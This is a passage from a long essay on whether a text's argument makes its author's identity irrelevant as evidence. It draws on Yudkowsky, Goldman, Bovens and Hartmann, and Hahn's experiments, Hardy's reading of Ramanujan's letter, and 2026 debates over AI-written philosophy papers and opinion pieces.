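| A good argument exists | 400 | 50 | about 89% |
| A good argument exists and the expert believes the claim | 360 | 45 | about 89% |
| A good argument exists and the expert does not believe the claim | 40 | 5 | about 89% |

Among claims with a good argument, the expert believes nine in ten of the true ones and nine in ten of the false ones, so setting aside the claims the expert rejects doesn't change the proportion that are true. The expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 0.76 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.8, for a reader who has not seen the argument, and 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, for a reader who has.

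The expert's opinion is also weaker evidence than the argument itself, because the expert sometimes misses a good argument and sometimes believes a claim without one.

### When the expert still adds something

The graph has no arrow directly from Truth to Expert belief, so it assumes that the expert learns about the claim only through the argument. The equation also assumes that the reader has the same argument in full and can tell that it is good. Real readers and experts often don't meet these conditions.

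A reader might recognise nine in ten good arguments but also be convinced half the time when no good argument for a claim exists. Of the 1,000 claims, 680 would seem well argued to this reader, and 410 of those, or about 60 per cent, would be true. Among the claims that the expert also believes, the figure rises to about 80 per cent, provided the expert does not fall for the same bad arguments. This reader would do better relying on the expert alone (74 per cent) than on the argument alone.

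Yudkowsky's own condition is that Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, or else "they're just impressive noises". The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that only a few technical fields offer complete cases to audiences able to understand them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people who can partly judge the arguments usually give authority too much weight, since experts follow one another too and errors in mathematics go unnoticed. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations are relevant that a lay reader would do even worse trying to check them than trying to pick the right authority.

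In 2024, a commenter saw the opposite mistake in American politics, where many people had decided not to trust experts. Popular cranks, the commenter wrote, do well with audiences who wrongly think they know enough to follow the arguments. One flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check can easily miss it.

The reader also needs the whole case, which is why Yudkowsky has David and Ernie declare that they can offer no better arguments. If Ernie has given all his reasons and they are poor, it doesn't matter whether he is a physicist. In the numerical example, claims without a good argument are true about 18 per cent of the time, whatever the expert thinks of them. But if Ernie has left out most of his reasons, his credentials still count, because the missing reasons may be better than those he gave. Hanson thought this was usual, since the arguments people present are often a small part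 of what convinced them.

Experts also know things that no single text contains. Suppose the expert has seen other evidence, and so believes 95 per cent of the true claims that have a good argument but only 60 per cent of the false ones. Of the 450 claims with a good argument, the expert accepts 380 true ones and 30 false ones, so agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 89 per cent to about 93. The expert rejects 20 true claims and 20 false ones, so disagreement lowers it from 89 per cent to 50. An informed expert's agreement adds little to a good argument because it is expected, but disagreement can cancel the argument's effect. If a pharmacologist read the unsigned essay about the medicine, found no fault in its reasoning and still thought that the medicine worked, a careful reader would look for a trial that the essay had left out.

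Yudkowsky concedes most of this. "In practice you can never completely eliminate reliance on authority," he writes, because good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence an author did consider doesn't remove that advantage. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that someone else spent thirty years acquiring. He thinks a reader should trust a statement about probability slightly more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, an eminent physicist who wrote on the subject, than if it comes from Yudkowsky himself. But he says a stronger argument can easily overcome this difference, and mentions that he once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

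How much evidence the author's identity adds depends on the subject. It may well be negligible for a page of algebra. For a medical argument, it could be more than the argument itself provides, because a specialist may know of a dozen trials that the text omits.

### Why authority does not screen off argument

One commenter complained that nothing in the essay supports its asymmetry, and said that rearranging a few words would produce an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky had assumed that evidence makes authorities believe things, but a medieval scholar might have replied that authority makes something count as evidence.

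The complaint is partly fair, because the equation follows from the arrows and cannot justify them. Another commenter defended the arrows by arguing that experts often change their beliefs in response to evidence, while evidence never changes in response to what experts believe. This is convincing for physical evidence such as rocks but less so for arguments, which people often write to defend what they already think. Suppose a doctor concludes from long experience that a treatment works, then writes an argument for it. The order is now Truth → Expert belief → Argument. Once a reader knows what the doctor believes, the persuasiveness of the argument reflects only the doctor's skill in making it, so in this case authority screens off argument.

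A reader can escape this trap by checking the argument's premises and reasoning. For example, a person's motive for citing three trials of a medicine does not affect whether those trials found a difference between the medicine and a placebo. The asymmetry therefore holds for readers who check, but may fail for those who go by how good the case sounds.

Other signs of quality can screen one another off in the same way, though they don't always. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), Dale Miller suggested that publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician replied that publication comes nowhere near screening off the author, because papers vary greatly even in top journals and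 the author has usually thought about the subject longest. Miller accepted this for authors whose work he knew, but he was not sure he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Yudkowsky's graph shows fairly exactly when this is a mistake. Someone who has checked an argument completely commits the fallacy by rejecting its conclusion because a chatbot wrote it, since the origin adds nothing to what the check has established. It is not a fallacy to ask where a conclusion came from after hearing only the conclusion.

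Few people on any side dispute that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher whose case against AI-written papers Daily Nous was discussing, grants this, though he thinks readers with little time need other evidence about what to read. Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Mathematics is the best case for judging the text alone, because a proof can contain its whole argument and a reader can check every step.

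### Hardy reads a letter from Madras

An unknown author can sometimes convince readers without proofs. On 16 January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. He introduced himself as a clerk in the Port Trust Office at Madras on £20 a year, with no university education, and enclosed pages of results. His biographers reported that he used to say a goddess inspired him with formulae in dreams, which would have put off most readers who judged results by their origin.

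Other mathematicians had thought little of Ramanujan. M. J. M. Hill, a professor in London, looked at some of his earlier work and decided he had "got on to wrong lines". According to Stephen Wolfram's *Who Was Ramanujan?*, two other British mathematicians, H. F. Baker and E. W. Hobson, apparently never answered him.

Ramanujan's letters to Hardy stated about 120 theorems, nearly all without proof. In *Ramanujan* (1940), Hardy recalled that he first looked for anything familiar, and found a classical result of Laplace's and a formula that had appeared in a 1907 paper. He proved two of the integrals, with a good deal more trouble than he had expected. Some formulae for infinite series were much harder than they looked, which made him think that Ramanujan had more general theorems he hadn't stated. Three others, he wrote, "defeated me completely". He concluded that they must be true, because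 nobody could have had the imagination to invent them if they were false.

He also considered whether the writer might be a fraud, and decided that "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". This is an argument about priors. Either a great mathematician or a brilliant enough fraud might have written the letter, so it does little to distinguish between them, and the judgment depends on how rare each kind of person is. It was very improbable that an unknown clerk was a great mathematician, but even more improbable that he was that good a fraud.

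Hardy judged the letter by its content, but not in the way that Arthur judges Charles. Arthur has a full technical case in front of him, whereas Hardy had hardly any arguments to screen off the author. He checked what he could, inferred from it that the writer was honest and of the highest class, and then believed the rest partly on the writer's word. In Magnus's terms, this was calibration followed by authority, and the evidence for the authority came from the letter itself.

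The method worked well, though not on everything. Hardy later picked out fifteen of the formulae as representative, and mathematicians have since verified thirteen, including the three that had baffled him. Of the other two, one was false and one misleading, but the false one led to important joint work by Hardy and Ramanujan on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

The claims about prime numbers did much worse. In his reply, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, Hardy sorted the results into those already known, those that were new but mainly curious, and those that seemed new and important. Wolfram notes that Hardy at once put only the claims about primes in the important group. Many of them were false. In his obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), Hardy explained that Ramanujan had not known the theory of functions of a complex variable, which the subject requires, and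 that Ramanujan's work on primes in India was "definitely wrong". Ramanujan's competence in one area had not carried over to the next, which is the usual weakness of calibration. Hardy had guarded against this by telling him that he needed to see proofs to judge the results properly.

Hardy needed a great deal of knowledge to get even this far with Ramanujan's letter. He was an expert on integrals, he knew what other people had published, and he could tell a deep formula from one that was merely complicated. He could also consult his colleague J. E. Littlewood. The letter included the apparently absurd statement that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and so on, without end, add up to −1/12. Mathematicians can give that statement a precise meaning, but a reader who discarded any text containing an obvious absurdity would have discarded this one. Ramanujan told Hardy that anyone who heard the statement would point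 him towards the lunatic asylum.

Readers without such training could not have repeated Hardy's check, and most people who believe that Ramanujan was a genius rely on the word of Hardy and later mathematicians. Judging the text alone greatly helped an unknown author, but it took a very well-informed reader.

### Good ideas in borrowed prose

Hardy did not think that Ramanujan had written the letters unaided. Ramanujan's English was probably not good enough, and Hardy seemed to remember him saying that friends had helped. "However, it was the mathematics that mattered," Hardy wrote, and that was Ramanujan's own. In 2026 several writers defended the use of language models with much the same argument.

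In March 2026 Megan McArdle, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, wrote that she used AI to find things to read, transcribe interviews and produce objections to her columns. Critics accused her of outsourcing her thinking. In *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text*, the American political commentator Richard Hanania (2026) argued that these objections apply equally to technology that people already accept, and that there is nothing inherently wrong with going further and having AI compose the text itself. He asked publications not to impose blanket bans on writers who need the help. In his view, language models can help people with good ideas and weak prose get a hearing and, in the words of his subtitle, "can make the public discourse more inclusive".

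Weak prose can hide good work. The editor of an Indian journal sent Ramanujan's first long article back more than once because the presentation was unclear. The economist Johan Fourie, in a working paper on delegating prose to AI, argues that the burden of writing in a particular language keeps good evidence out of scholarship, and that institutions should remove that burden. But he wants authors to write their own account first and delegate the language afterwards, because he thinks someone who hands over the first attempt to put a problem into words may end up with a better text and weaker judgment.

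Hanania's one condition is that writers must disclose their use of AI, because they owe readers any information that readers might find relevant. This fits poorly with judging the text alone, since a reader who has checked an argument completely learns nothing about its truth from the disclosure. The condition makes sense for readers who check only part of a text and rely on the writer for the rest, as most newspaper readers do.

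The economist Tyler Cowen expects readers to stop caring where a text came from. In Marginal Revolution's *You will learn to love AI writing*, an excerpt from an article he published in July 2026, he says he wants AI writing to lose its clichés and become good enough to fool him. He compares it to Paul Simon's song "American Tune". Simon took a central melody from Bach, who had taken it from a love song Hans Leo Hassler wrote in 1601, and few listeners know or mind. Cowen thinks that with text, too, "much of the time we will not even know" the origin. The comparison works for writing that people read for pleasure, because the song itself is all a listener needs. It fits a clinical trial report less well, because the reader can't check the report against the patients.

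Daniel Kodsi, the editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, has put the position most generally. In passages that appear in Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026), Kodsi argues that the point of writing is to communicate, not to show what one mind can do unaided. Writers have always relied on teachers, editors, dictionaries and stock phrases, and he regards AI as another such support. He would first ask whether the writing is "true, useful, illuminating, or worth reading". He applies this to scholarship too, where assistants and reviewers already shape what appears under an author's name: "What matters is the research, not the researcher."

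The critic who quotes Kodsi replies that academic publication exists mainly so that other specialists can criticize results and correct the researcher's methods as well as the claims. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* objects more broadly that readers want the thinking behind the words. Kodsi's position also has a difficulty on its own terms. Readers can usually tell from a text whether it is illuminating, and often whether it is useful, but they frequently cannot tell whether it is true, which is why they asked about the researcher in the first place.

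Some editors have accepted AI prose but still insist on a known author. In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion piece for the *Wall Street Journal* that criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's interventions in the bond markets. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Druckenmiller compared the practice to using a calculator. Paul Gigot, who runs the paper's opinion pages, defended him, saying that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". By that test the author's name still counts, and Druckenmiller's did because he was a famous investor rebuking his former protégé. People in Washington and on Wall Street shared the article before they knew that AI had written it, and kept sharing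 it afterwards.

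## The case for treating the author as evidence

Gigot cared whether Druckenmiller had the standing to make his argument, and many readers of an opinion page would care too. Few of them can check a claim about the bond market, but they can ask who is making it and how often that person has been right. Several philosophers and psychologists have argued that ignoring the answers wastes evidence.

### Blind trust

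John Hardwig's 1985 paper on how much readers depend on other people gives the example of a physics experiment that measured how long certain short-lived particles last. The report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work alone, so even they believed its conclusion partly on one another's word.

A lay reader usually lacks some of the expert's premises, cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and has never heard most of the objections that specialists have raised and answered. Hardwig therefore described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. He still thought people could gain knowledge this way, but blind trust gives a reader no way to tell a good expert from a bad one.

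Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a reader who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to think they are good. Suppose a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Or suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, learning about the speaker changes how much reason you have to believe the same words.

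### A novice and two experts

Goldman was mainly interested in a harder case, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject firm enough to settle the question. A general right to believe what people say does not help, because the novice cannot believe both.

Suppose a pharmacologist publishes a reply to the unsigned essay on the medicine. Some statements in the exchange are what Goldman calls exoteric, meaning that a novice can find out whether they are true. Others are esoteric, meaning that only people with the right training can. Most of the important premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice usually can't judge how well they support the conclusion either.

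Goldman distinguished two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. In **direct argumentative justification**, the novice gains good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion, and believes the conclusion on that basis. In **indirect argumentative justification**, the novice infers from the way someone argues that the person probably knows more than their opponent and is therefore more likely to be right. If a pharmacologist answers every point in an essay, and the essay's author answers none of the pharmacologist's, the novice has some reason to prefer the pharmacologist's view even without being able to judge any of the answers.

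Goldman warned that indirect justification is delicate. A quick, smooth reply may show that the speaker has thought about the objection before, or only that they are practiced at debating. Scott Brewer, a legal scholar whom Goldman cites, pointed out that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner, as in court cases.

Arguments are one of five sources of evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use. The table shows what remains of each when the author is unknown.

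| Source of evidence | When the author is unknown |
|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Remains, though an unsigned author may never reply to critics |
| Agreement from other experts | Remains for the claim, if the text is independent of those experts |
| Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials | Credentials disappear, but a journal's verdict on the text remains |
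| Interests and biases | Mostly disappears |
| Track record | Disappears, unless the author keeps to one pseudonym |

Agreement is less useful than it looks. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is reliable, each follower is exactly as reliable, but counting the followers adds nothing. When two people, X and Y, both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio is

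(chance that X believes it if it is true ÷ chance if it is false) × (chance that Y then agrees if it is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose X believes 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 4. If Y always copies X, Y's agreement has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio stays at 4. The same is true if Y copies X only 80 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. But if Y checks X's reasons and accepts 90 per cent of X's true beliefs and only 45 per cent of the false ones, the combined ratio rises to 8. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y has some way to tell true claims from false ones that doesn't depend entirely on X. A reader who finds that the unsigned essay agrees with a published review can't tell whether its author reached the same conclusion independently or paraphrased the review.

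An author's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers of a favourable study can allow for this only if they know who paid for it, which an anonymous summary does not tell them.

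Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of all. A novice can judge them because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea how to repair an engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has finished. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were thousands of ways to be wrong, almost certainly knows something the novice doesn't. The novice can then give some credit to the people this expert has trained or recommends.

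A record of this kind has to be tied to a name, so whether an unsigned text is right or wrong has no effect on its author's record.

### Whether the novice's problem has a solution

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that Goldman's criteria are sensible and that people already use them. But he argues that they can't help a reader who doesn't know whom to trust, because applying them in a long-running dispute takes expertise.

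His main example is climate change. A well-prepared industry spokesman will outshine a genuine climate scientist in debate, unless the scientist also debates well. Most climate scientists agree with one another, but sceptics put this down to groupthink. It is hard to check whether the scientists are independent enough, because they have to rely on one another. For example, a biologist who is not an expert on evolution is right to reject hypotheses that conflict with the theory of evolution. The right amount of deference varies from field to field. Both sides also have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science. Sceptics take money from interested companies, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige.

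Levy thinks track records do no better. They help people judge mechanics, although even there a driver whose new brake pads work well doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. If a record were clear enough for novices to read, the dispute would usually be over already. In the hard cases, experts disagree about the record itself. For example, researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, but there is also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

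Levy compares the novice to what philosophers call an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgment on another. Such judgments are usually unreliable even though the trespasser has scientific training. A novice who decides whether a whole field's consensus is healthy is doing much the same thing with less training.

He concludes that the criteria can extend trust that people already have but cannot create it. Readers who trust universities also trust the experts universities employ, and then the claims those experts make. Climate sceptics reason the same way from different starting points. Checking credentials more carefully wouldn't help them, because they would check with the institutions they already trust.

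This argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years, often because somebody works to keep them going. It is much weaker for the many ordinary questions on which no one is trying to mislead the reader. It also doesn't support judging the text alone, because Levy thinks novices have even less chance of settling the issue themselves. His account suggests a difficulty with unsigned texts, because if trust passes from institutions to people and from people to claims, the reader has no source on which to base trust in a text with no known author or publisher.

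Levy would rather improve the signals than train the readers. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, governments passed laws and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges to do what personal reputation had done. He thinks information now needs something equivalent, but worries about the power this could give whoever runs it.

### The arithmetic of a partly reliable source

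How much the author matters depends on how reliable different authors are. In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model in which a source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source asserts a claim if and only if it is true. An unreliable source asserts it with probability a, whether or not it is true.

If the claim is true, the probability that the source asserts it is r + (1 − r)a, because a reliable source certainly will and an unreliable one may. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source could assert it, and the probability is (1 − r)a. The likelihood ratio is therefore

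[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ [(1 − r)a]

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable, and let a be the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim whether or not it is true, here 0.5. If r is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and the probability that the claim is true rises to about 0.83. If the same sentence comes from a source with an r of 0.3, the ratio is 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9, and the probability rises only to about 0.32.

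Now suppose the sentence is unsigned and equally likely to have come from either source. On average r is 0.6, so the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, and the probability that the sentence is true is 0.5. This is a little lower than the midpoint between 0.83 and 0.32 because the worse source is more likely to make an improbable claim. The better source would assert this one about 23 per cent of the time and the worse one about 41 per cent, so after reading it the reader should put the chance that the better source wrote it at only 36 per cent.

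An author's interests affect how strongly their claim counts as evidence. A company would probably praise its own product whether or not the praise was true, so a, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway, is close to 1. Even if r, the chance that the company is reliable, is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is only about 10. If the company admits a fault that an unreliable company would admit only one time in ten, the ratio is 91 with the same r.

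Unreliability also limits how much strong evidence can support a claim. Suppose the source reports a trial result instead of simply asserting a claim, and the reader cannot check the report. With r at 0.6 and a at 0.5, a result with a likelihood ratio of 9 when seen directly has a ratio of about 2.8 as a report. A ratio of 99 falls to about 3.9, and even a ratio of a trillion stays below 4, because there is still a 40 per cent chance that the source is unreliable. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) attributes this levelling off to the way content and source combine. They multiply, so a reader can't score them separately and add the scores. The ceiling disappears if the reader can check the trial result directly. This is the situation in which, on Yudkowsky's account, the argument screens off the author.

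### How people combine content and source

Hahn and her colleagues tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. In one experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, Dave cites one experiment or fifty, and says he read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10.

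The amount of evidence and the source both had large effects on ratings, and the source's effect was larger. Strong evidence combined with a good source raised ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This fits the model, in which fifty experiments are much weaker evidence if Dave's source may have made them up.

In another experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated whether an imaginary energy drink called FIZZ would give them more energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message came either from an independent consumer watchdog or from the same kind of circular email. A strong version gave figures, such as a 6 per cent improvement in athletes' speed over 200 metres. A weaker one quoted sports stars, and a very weak one praised the bubbles.

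The weaker message changed beliefs more when it came from the watchdog than when it came from the junk email. For the strong message, the source made no significant difference, even though the students could not check any of the figures. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Hahn and colleagues consider the result compatible with their model, in which the gap between two sources can shrink once a message is convincing enough. They also saw some sign of a ceiling, since average belief after the strong message from the watchdog reached only 7.6 out of 10, though people often avoid the ends of a scale.

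The figures may also have made the email itself look more reliable. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge a source by what it says. They asked 131 people, mostly from Lund University in Sweden, to rate a person's reliability before and after hearing that person make a claim. Some heard an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Others heard an unexpected claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies. Expected claims raised the speaker's reliability rating by about 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.1.

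When the researchers repeated this with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, expected claims again raised reliability ratings by about 0.5 points. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, a drop too small and uncertain to confirm or rule out the effect. In a further experiment, 416 people rated how convincing they found a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine can prevent heart attacks. Some had first seen the same speaker say something expected or unexpected, and the researchers did not ask them about the speaker's reliability. They found the neutral claim about 0.6 points more convincing after an expected statement than after an unexpected one.

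The Bovens–Hartmann model predicts that a reader will trust a source more after it makes a plausible claim and less after it makes an implausible one. If a reader thinks a source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and the source asserts something with a prior probability of 0.8, that chance should rise to about 71 per cent. If the claim's prior probability is 0.2, the chance that the source is reliable should fall to about 38 per cent.

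The model did not predict that the least trustworthy speakers would make people believe a claim less. When a clinical nurse specialist said that valium was good for a cough, people tended to believe it more, but when a drug addict said so, they believed it less than before. In the first experiment on this, with 99 people, unreliable speakers lowered ratings by about 0.7 points on average, and on Mechanical Turk the fall was 1.7. The formula above cannot produce a fall, because even a source with an r of 0 has a likelihood ratio of 1. Collins and colleagues think that people treated these speakers as "anti-reliable", taking what they said as evidence against it. A rival model by the philosophers Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere allows this. Or people may have first read the unattributed claim as if an ordinary, fairly honest person had made it, then lowered their rating when they found out who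 had.

Judging a source by its content is reasonable, and Hardy did it with Ramanujan's letter. But it can make a reader's mistakes harder to correct. Someone who is confident of a false belief will trust everyone who contradicts it less, including the people who are right, and will then discount whatever else they say. If readers treat their opponents as more likely to be wrong than right, good evidence from the other side will move them away from the truth. Collins and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to political polarisation. Hiding the author's name prevents a reader from starting with such a prejudice, but not from forming one while reading.

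Knowing who wrote a text can also change what it means. Hahn and colleagues describe research on faint praise, in which a reference letter calls a university applicant named James punctual and polite. If the writer knows James's work well, the letter lowers the reader's opinion of him, because the writer would have mentioned any talent he had. The same words from someone who hardly knows him may not have that effect. If the letter is unsigned, the reader can see that it doesn't mention talent but can't tell whether the writer knew James well enough to judge it.

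### Schwitzgebel's evidence about evidence

In 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used similar reasoning to argue that journals in his field should reject papers written by AI, and to explain why he would rather not receive AI-written philosophical emails. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length. He says that when an expert emails an argument for a view, the expert's authorship is evidence that the view is worth thinking about. He calls this evidence about evidence, or meta-evidence, and says it would count even if a language model had produced exactly the same text. In the model above, expert authorship raises r even though the words are the same.

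Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why human authorship carries this information. An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities that the expert may not be aware of. And approving a sentence takes much less thought than writing one, because it is easy to let a nearly right word stand once it is on the page. Someone who signs a model's text after checking it has therefore contributed only "passive after-the-fact assent". He doesn't object to every use of language models in writing.

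He thinks readers need this kind of evidence to decide what to read, when to stop and look up a source, and how far to let an author's habits of thought influence their own. Before AI, a commenter called Meme had always assumed that a difficult passage in a philosophy paper would turn out to make sense, and so was worth the struggle. Meme had no such confidence in difficult passages written by the language model Claude. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, had the same experience. This shows that readers use the author to decide how much effort a passage deserves before they can judge its content. It doesn't show that Claude's passages were worse.

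Journals supply meta-evidence on a larger scale. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), philosophers who want to know the state of a debate nearly always turn to written work, especially work that has gone through academic channels. Schwitzgebel argues that giving official approval is a growing part of a journal's function. Publication in *Ethics* or *Noûs* is evidence that several experts judged a paper by demanding standards and thought it worth reading.

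### Whether acceptance makes the author redundant

Critics can also use the value of a journal's approval to argue against Schwitzgebel. On Daily Nous, a commenter called Marketeer asked why publication isn't still strong evidence when an AI-written paper passes peer review at a prestigious journal. Knowing the author might help a reader choose among unpublished drafts, but referees have already read a published paper closely. Dale Miller, who had raised the same doubt about papers in *Ethics*, concluded that it was unclear what Schwitzgebel's argument implied for journals.

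Whether the author still matters once a paper has been accepted depends on how accurate the referees are. Suppose that 30 per cent of human-written submissions to a journal are worth publishing but only 10 per cent of AI-written ones are, and that referees accept 80 per cent of the good papers and 5 per cent of the bad ones. About 87 per cent of the accepted human papers will be good, against 64 per cent of the accepted AI papers, so the author still matters. If the referees accept only 1 per cent of the bad papers, the figures become about 97 and 90 per cent, and the author matters much less.

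These figures hold only if referees are equally good at spotting weak papers by people and by AI. If language models are better than people at making a weak argument look respectable, acceptance will be weaker evidence of quality for AI papers. But the example shows that a journal with very good referees has little to gain from asking who wrote a paper. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), the philosopher Graham Harman said that the submissions he suspects AI wrote generally have visible faults that would get them rejected whoever the author was. In one recent case, at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms. Referees can reject such papers on content alone, but this leaves open what to do about an AI paper without obvious faults.

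### A rule that editors cannot check

Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter, agreed with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but objected to making human authorship a condition of publication. Plagiarism rules work because an editor can find the original and compare it. A model's text has no original, so editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. An author would then need either a reputation for honesty or a style that those particular editors take to be human. Blind review is supposed to make it unnecessary to know who an author is, and Alshanetsky thought the rule would make it necessary again.

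Promises do seem weak. Another commenter cited a 2025 paper by Y. He and Y. Bu, which found that authors had disclosed AI use in only 76 of 75,000 papers, far fewer than had probably used it. Software does better than an editor judging by ear, but it isn't conclusive either. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars* (Statistical Modeling, 2026) describes an audit in which one AI detector missed about a tenth of the passages where a model had imitated a particular author's style.

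Ewesmont replied that a rule can be useful without catching everyone. Editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and reject the obvious ones, and a public policy will discourage some people from submitting AI papers. This is reasonable up to a point, but the rule would mostly catch careless users, and the papers that got through would carry an undeserved assurance of human authorship. Readers who relied on that assurance could be worse off than readers who knew that nobody had checked.

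### Whether human experts write better

Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on the premise that "human experts think differently and better than LLMs." A commenter called Matt thought both "differently" and "better" were open to challenge. Matt suggested that human brains may also work by predicting what comes next, and had found recent models rather good at grasping what a writer was trying to say.

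Other philosophers hold a stronger version of the premise. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argues that subjects such as beauty and obligation presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which software lacks. If this is right, a model's essay on grief has a defect that readers might not be able to see in the text. But the argument would apply much less to an essay about logic, and a model that feels nothing might still report accurately on what people have written about grief.

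Mathematics offers the clearest evidence about what models can do. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a model called Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, and mathematicians began checking it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran described talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the others were badly written. By this account the models were already doing original work but still wrote poorly, which partly supports Schwitzgebel's point about choice of words.

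Patrick Lin, another philosopher, doubted that we can infer much about philosophy from success in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof and agree on the answer, whereas philosophers can usually only debate a claim. If he is right, the author matters more in philosophy because readers can settle less by examining the content. It is also harder to judge how reliable philosophers or models are, since neither has the kind of track record that Goldman's novice could check.

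Estimates of a source's reliability can also go out of date. In the same discussion, Kris Rhodes wrote that if a computer merely claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, the claim would not be worth reading, though this might change in a few years. If models became more reliable than human experts on some philosophical question, Schwitzgebel's reasoning would give readers a reason to choose the model's paper over the human's before opening either.

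## The case that a text needs someone behind it

Some philosophers and bloggers think an author's name is more than a clue to quality. They see a writer as a party to an exchange, someone who vouches for the words and can answer questions about them. On this view, readers would lose that if a machine replaced the author, even if the machine were right more often or wrote the same words.

### Taking someone's word

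Philosophers call one version of this idea the assurance view of testimony. Richard Moran developed it in 2005 in "Getting Told and Being Believed", and Edward Hinchman defended a similar view the same year in "Telling as Inviting to Trust". A critical review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews starts from an everyday case in which Sang-Hee tells someone the store closes early tonight, and the listener changes plans.

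The listener could treat Sang-Hee's words as a sign, like a dark shop window, and estimate how often such signs are right. Moran thinks this leaves out that Sang-Hee, by telling the listener, made herself responsible for the truth of the statement. That gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does. Nickel, another philosopher, illustrates the contrast with a man called Frost, who says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. Someone who believes Frost does not weigh his claim against the other evidence, as they would weigh a gap on the shelf.

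Moran built on an example from Paul Grice, in which someone wants a husband to know that his wife is too friendly with another man. A photograph of the two would convince him even if he found it on the pavement. He would learn nothing from a drawing of the same scene unless he thought somebody had drawn it to inform him. Most factual claims in a text resemble the drawing. The unsigned essay's statement that three large trials found no benefit is weak evidence unless somebody meant it as information.

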